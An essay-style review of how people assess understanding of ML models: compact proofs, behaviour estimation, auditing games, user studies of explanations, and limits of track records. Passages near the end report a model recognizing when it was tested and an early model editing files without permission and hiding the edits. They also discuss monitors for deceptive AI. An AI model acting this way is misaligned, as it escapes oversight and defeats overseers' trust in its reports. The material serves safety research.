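Another approach measures understanding by what it allows people to prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can check them all. Doing so gives each model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, and requires no knowledge of how the network works, but it takes around $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations.

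The researchers examined the networks and found that each one gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers barely matters. Some of this structure makes a shorter proof possible. If a network is right on certain simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more mixed sequences made from the same numbers, so the computer needs to check only the simple ones.

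| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the network's internals | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| How the network's parts fit together | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also how attention and copying work | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder limits on the unexplained parts | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row is about four million times shorter than checking everything, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proofs guarantee much less because the researchers' explanation is only approximately true of the networks.

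Unlike loss recovered, these proofs have to assume that every unexplained part does as much damage as it could, so harmful behaviour in those parts can't go uncounted. The guarantee also reflects how accurate the explanation is. Several of the shorter proofs treat a network's attention as depending only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks where this was closer to true.

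The same strictness makes the approach hard to extend to larger networks. Suppose 100 parts of a network each have an unexplained error of size 0.01. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel and typically total about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1.0 unless someone can show why they cancel. In one step of their proofs, Gross and colleagues found that the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that such errors often fail to build up for reasons that have no short explanation.

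*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score any explanation of a network's mechanism for both accuracy and simplicity. So far, the evidence comes from single-layer networks and a task with a precise definition of success, which nobody has for a task like giving helpful answers.

The accuracy that a proof guarantees is a lower limit on the model's performance on the inputs the proof covers, rather than a proxy for it. The proof's length, however, is a proxy for people's understanding, and it could be a bad one because a computer might find a short proof that no person can follow.

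### Estimating behaviour without sampling it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, now seeks good estimates instead of guarantees. A researcher there, writing in a personal capacity, describes the goal as estimating a network's behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation.

For example, suppose a single unit's input $x$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its output is $\max(0, x)$. Averaging the outputs for 100 random inputs gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.06. Someone who knows the unit's formula can instead calculate the exact average, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ or about 0.40, without any samples. For a whole network, ARC works out the statistics of one layer's outputs, uses them to work out the next layer's, and so on.

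The rule behind these methods is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. The researcher's example is estimating what share of the numbers below $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers at random and finds that 530 do. A sampling estimate would be 53%. An estimate that follows the rule starts at 50%, since neither kind has an obvious reason to be more common, and corrects only for the 1,000 numbers checked, which hardly change it because there are about a billion in total. The true share is in fact extremely close to 50%. But if a pattern favoured one kind, the estimate would be badly wrong until someone found the pattern and included it.

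When failures are too rare to show up in tests, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. An estimate based on the network's structure could in principle distinguish a rate of one in a billion from zero without anyone observing a failure.

Scoring understanding itself is still a distant hope. ARC has a method that beats sampling for one common type of network, on average over random weights, but the networks people care about are trained. An ARC researcher admits that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of the structure that training produces, and writes that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The method would also need samples of real inputs to reflect what people ask a model, so a change in use could make the estimate wrong.

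Checking the estimates would be difficult as well. Researchers can check an estimate for a common behaviour against a very large sample, but they can't do this for a behaviour too rare to sample. They would have to infer accuracy on rare behaviours from accuracy on common ones. A program could also produce all these estimates without anyone understanding the network.

### Requiring developers to understand their models

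In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed evaluating how well developers understand their models as well as how the models behave. He was concerned that a deceptive model could behave well on every test. Under his proposal, a developer would have to show what sort of model its training had produced and why, and the requirements would become stricter as models became more capable. He still thought behavioural tests were suitable for measuring capabilities, because a model that hides an ability would usually reveal it after further training on the relevant task.

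Hubinger acknowledged that nobody knew how to demonstrate this kind of understanding and considered the existing methods insufficient. One of them, causal scrubbing, starts from an explanation of which parts of a network matter for some behaviour. Researchers replace the activations that supposedly don't matter with activations from other inputs, then check that performance is preserved. But the explanation "every part matters" passes automatically, because it leaves nothing to replace. Checking all 16.8 million inputs similarly gives a perfect guarantee without demonstrating understanding, so Gross and colleagues also measure the length of a proof.

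Another method is an auditing game, in which one team deliberately trains a hidden flaw into a model and other teams try to find it. In a game Anthropic reported in 2025, three of the four teams found the hidden objective, and the team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. Because the organisers know the right answer, an empty explanation is less likely to pass. However, the game measures how well people find planted flaws, and flaws that arise by accident in training may be harder to find.

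Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explanations could serve as evaluations if they met three scientific standards. An explanation should be falsifiable, so that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and under small changes. It should also be predictive, so that it implies what the model will do in untested conditions. They rate four common families of methods against these standards.

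| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Models that predict through concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Maps of the model's attention | No | No | No |
| Probes that read information from activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements. The paper reports no new experiments but supports the ratings with earlier results, for example that the features an autoencoder learns depend on its training data.

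Lee and colleagues show why predictions matter by imagining a system that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "the" has to be masculine or feminine. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that leads the system to choose the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would be harmless. Both explanations fit every sentence in the training data and would fit any held-out sentences from the same source. But they make different predictions for a sentence about a male teacher, so testing that sentence would help determine which is right, whereas adding more sentences about male doctors would not.

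The inductive bias probe tests a model's grasp of its subject in a similar way, using new tasks to check a hypothesis about what the model has learned. Both tests are informative because somebody had a particular alternative in mind. They don't rule out explanations nobody has thought of, such as that a neuron responds to short words.

If regulators scored developers by the share of their predictions that came true, the score would be another proxy, and developers could raise it by making easy predictions. Independent evaluators could make this harder by choosing the test conditions after the developer has committed to an explanation. They could also ask someone who has seen only the model's ordinary test results to make the same predictions, and give the developer credit only for doing better than that person. This would measure how much the explanation adds to the ordinary test results,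 though only for the conditions the evaluators thought to include.

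## When is a good score enough without understanding?

Explanations of a large network take a lot of work to produce and are hard to check, so it is useful to know when people can safely do without one. "Understanding" here mostly means people's grasp of the model.

### Goals that nobody can fully state

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that an explanation is unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem well and validated the system in real use, so that they trust it even though it isn't perfect. Their examples include ad servers and aircraft collision avoidance systems. In other cases, they think explanation is needed because of incompleteness, meaning that nobody has managed to write down everything the system is supposed to achieve.

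Incompleteness is different from statistical uncertainty. Let $R(f)$ be the expected error that a test estimates, and let $M(f)$ be the harm that the metric leaves out. The full cost of using the model is $C(f) = R(f) + M(f)$, so the test score differs from it by

$$\hat{R}(f) - C(f) = \underbrace{\hat{R}(f) - R(f)}_{\text{sampling error}} - \underbrace{M(f)}_{\text{what the metric omits}}$$

With 100 times as many test cases, the sampling error typically shrinks by a factor of ten, but $M(f)$ stays the same. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a clinical system that tries to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. Suppose drug A lowers cholesterol by 40 points in people who take it and drug B by 30, but half of patients give up A and only a tenth give up B. Averaged over everyone with a prescription, A lowers cholesterol by 20 points and B by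 27. A test that covers only people who take the drug would favor A, and a larger test would only increase confidence in that wrong choice.

When a score leaves out part of the goal, people can sometimes add the missing part instead of asking for explanations. Once someone measures how many patients stop taking each drug, choosing between the drugs requires no insight into the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that this sometimes works, since researchers have formally defined fairness and privacy and made progress on both without interpretability. But it works only for gaps that somebody has noticed. The pneumonia team discovered the asthma problem by reading a rule, and only then could they have added a requirement to address it.

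### The case for reliability alone

Medicine often relies on treatments that nobody can explain. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that lithium's effect on mood is still unexplained after half a century of use. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. London concluded that where people know little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler puts patients at risk.

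He thought the asthma case showed that a model should be used only for decisions somebody has validated it for, not that models need to be readable. He wanted regulators to approve each system for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions.

This approach works only if someone notices that the task differs from the test. A hospital could easily have thought that accuracy in predicting deaths was the right test for a model used to decide whom to admit. Some bioethicists also reply that patients' health depends on what doctors do with a prediction, so a less accurate model that doctors can interpret may still lead to better results.

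The comparison with drugs doesn't support relying on a held-out score alone, because a drug trial measures whether patients get better, while a held-out score measures whether predictions match labels. London accepted this and asked for trials that compare a system with ordinary care on outcomes that matter to patients.

Durán and Formanek (2018) give a more general argument in *Grounds for Trust*. They were writing about computer simulations, which involve far more steps than a person could check. Their argument builds on reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck.

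Goldman's theory doesn't require people to have evidence that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that requirement and call the result computational reliabilism. They list four sources of evidence:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements
- agreement between models with different structures
- a record of past successes and failures
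- expert judgement, which they consider weak on its own

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies this theory to medical AI, and Durán has since extended it to algorithms in general.

Agreement between neural networks is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because networks trained on the same data can all learn the same shortcut. Durán and Formanek also concede that the methods used to show reliability must themselves be reliable, and they leave open where this regress ends.

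### Conditions for trusting a track record

Durán and Formanek expect a process that was reliable in one situation to be reliable in a similar one, "all things being equal". For a predictive model, this expectation requires stable circumstances, visible errors and enough repeated trials.

Circumstances are often less stable than they look. For example, the same sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals. Even a long record of success may include too few trials to tell us much about very rare failures, as the rule of three shows.

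The visibility of errors receives less attention. Suppose a system handles $N$ cases a day, makes a serious error in a share $r$ of them, and people notice a share $v$ of those errors. If errors occur independently, then

$$\text{expected days until someone notices an error} = \frac{1}{N\,r\,v}, \qquad \text{expected errors by then} = \frac{1}{v}$$

If people notice half of a model's errors, they can expect to discover the problem by the second error. If they notice only one in a hundred, they can expect the model to make about 100 errors before they discover the problem, and its record will look perfect until then.

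### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that when a model's track record isn't enough, people can't rely on current methods of explaining individual decisions to help them reject the bad ones. A heat map may show that a model used the right part of a lung image, but that part contains both signs of disease and irrelevant details such as texture. The doctor can't tell which of these mattered and may assume that the model used what a doctor would have. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead.

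Experiments can test the safeguard by treating a person as a classifier of the model's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers the person overrides, and specificity is the share of right answers the person accepts.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Three car experts had determined the right answers. Participants saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cars so that this advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw written reasons for the advice. Separately, half saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone.

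| What participants saw | Overrode wrong advice (sensitivity) | Accepted right advice (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasons | 40.0% | 69.9% |
| Written reasons | 37.7% | 74.6% |
| Overall verdict only | 41.9% | 69.8% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 35.8% | 74.7% |

If people overrode advice at random, their sensitivity and specificity would add up to 100%. In this experiment, the sum was 110% without written reasons and 112% with them, so participants could barely tell good advice from bad. The reasons did raise the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points, mainly because participants agreed more often with advice that was usually right. Participants in the four groups were right between 62% and 67% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice.

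Showing the separate verdicts made people more likely to accept wrong advice. Participants seem to have treated agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more accurate when they agreed.

Clinicians don't clearly do better with explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated how far along pregnancies were from ultrasound images, using 65 images in each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days when they saw a model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation made up of similar parts of images from the model's training data. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations, although confidence rose slightly on average.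 The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from explanations.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a larger experiment with a similar result, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also had heat maps. The difference between the last two was again not significant.

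Wrong explanations can also be persuasive. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which people's first answer differed from an AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a written explanation, people without experience of AI switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. The paper reports these figures without a statistical test. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations made no significant difference to how often people followed wrong advice, but participants rated them as more useful than no explanation.

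Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) that explanations can be useful without reproducing a model's exact reasoning. People rely on human experts whose stated reasons may not match how they reached their judgements. Their best evidence is an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than radiologists with only the model's predictions. The radiologists with heat maps were more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones, the pattern missing among the car buyers.

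The results may be mixed because only some explanations let people check the answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes helping people check an answer from helping them predict what the model will do. A radiologist can look at a highlighted patch and decide whether it contains a lesion. But a fluent paragraph about why a car is overpriced may give a buyer nothing to check, especially one who doesn't know what such cars usually cost.

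These experiments test explanations of individual decisions, mostly with users who have little time. They don't test the kind of inspection that exposed the asthma rule, in which experts studied a whole model before anyone used it. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) argues that explanation is still the main tool against losing control of such systems, and that clinical validation alone can't prevent that loss. The evidence that explanations often fail at the bedside doesn't refute this argument, but it is a good reason not to treat a doctor's reading of a heat map as a dependable safeguard.

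### Can an opaque model help people understand its subject?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher of science Emily Sullivan argues that scientists can learn a lot about the world from a model they can't follow. She argues that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. For comparison, she discusses a classic simulation in which people's mild preferences about their neighbours produce segregated cities. A researcher can learn from this simulation without knowing how the programmer implemented it.

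Sullivan contrasts two neural networks, one that classifies skin lesions and one that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Both are opaque, but a large body of medical research connects the appearance of a lesion with cancer, so the skin network can add to what doctors understand. The face network's developers appealed to a contested theory about prenatal hormones, but the network may instead have used differences in grooming or in how people take photographs. Sullivan thinks scientists could learn more from the face network if they had better evidence about faces, even if the network stayed just as opaque.

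Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that her claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding. They argue that if understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain why it happens, people's poor grasp of deep networks does limit what they can learn from them. A doctor could learn from the skin network that certain lesions tend to be cancerous without learning why.

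Link uncertainty can also be hard to reduce without looking inside the model. Research on lesions supports a classifier that uses the lesion, but not one that uses the ink a doctor drew around it, and either could score well on held-out data. Sullivan accepts some of this, since she thinks researchers need at least a rough idea of what a model responds to, so the disagreement is fairly narrow. Scientists need to know enough about the model to tell which evidence applies, though they may not need to know what every weight does.

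### Inspecting advanced AI systems

The same dispute has higher stakes for general-purpose AI systems, whose developers want to rule out harmful behaviour that tests may never reveal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people can't reliably predict or rule out such behaviour because nobody can see how these systems reach decisions. He hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI that would check a model for a wide range of problems, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most of them by 2027. He also warns that AI systems are improving faster than the methods for inspecting them.

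Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of neural networks, is more pessimistic about interpretability in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Because current tools leave part of a network's activity unexplained, researchers might find evidence of deception but can't show that there is none. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests would solve this problem either. He recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

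How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and an inspection of the models' internals misses 30%. If the failures are independent, only 3% of deceptive models pass both. If the inspection misses every model that the tests miss, 10% pass both, the same as with the tests alone.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest. Both want more interpretability research, and a method could detect most problems without being reliable enough to certify that a particular system isn't deceptive. They disagree about how much assurance inspecting a model could eventually give.

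Developers have begun to report inspections of this kind in the system cards they publish with new models. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers inspected Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found internal signs that it recognized when it was being tested. When they suppressed these signs, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so the test scores alone would have made it look slightly safer than it was.

The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an early version that found a way to edit files without permission and then kept the edits out of the project's change history. Features that researchers associate with concealment were active while it did so, which supports the interpretation that the model was hiding its actions rather than making a mistake. However, the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they inspected the model's features. These cases show that inspection can change how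 people interpret a result, but they don't show what share of hidden problems it would find.

### An eye-screening program and a general-purpose system

A program like IDx-DR and a general-purpose AI system can both have excellent scores, but they differ on almost every condition for relying on those scores.

| Condition | Eye-screening program | General-purpose system |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that people can state | Mostly: refer people whose disease is more than mild | Only partly, because users bring tasks that nobody listed |
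| Stable circumstances | Yes, while the clinic keeps similar cameras and patients | No, and the system may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| Visible errors | False alarms within weeks, but misses only if someone re-examines unflagged patients | Often not, for instance when it plants a hidden flaw in a program |
| Enough trials | Yes, a few hundred patients with the disease give a useful estimate | Not for failures as rare as one in millions |
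| Damage from one error | Serious, but limited to one patient | Possibly widespread |

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, 10% of whom have the disease, and the program performs as IDx-DR did in its trial. It leaves about 8,300 people unflagged, about 128 of whom have the disease. If specialists re-examine a random tenth of the unflagged patients, they should find about 13 misses. If a new camera cuts the sensitivity to 70%, they should find about 30. The clinic would probably notice the difference and could stop using the program or choose a new threshold, even if nobody knew how the network analyses a photograph.

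Now suppose a general-purpose system carries out a million tasks a day and does serious damage in one task in 10 million, and people notice 1% of those cases. By the formula above, people would take 1,000 days on average to notice the first case, and about 100 cases would have occurred by then. Ruling out such a failure rate before release would take 30 million tests without a failure, each checked well enough to detect hidden damage.

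A monitor that reads the system's internals could help even if it were far from reliable. If it raised the share of cases that people notice from 1% to 20%, the average wait would fall to 50 days and the number of cases to about five. But even with a specificity of 99.9%, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, or about 50,000 for every real case it caught. People would need an easy way to check alarms, or a monitor with a much higher specificity.

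The same model can meet these conditions in one job and fail them in another. If a hospital used a general-purpose system only to classify retinal photographs, it could test the system and audit its misses as it would with the eye-screening program. But the resulting score wouldn't be evidence that the system could safely run the hospital's computers.
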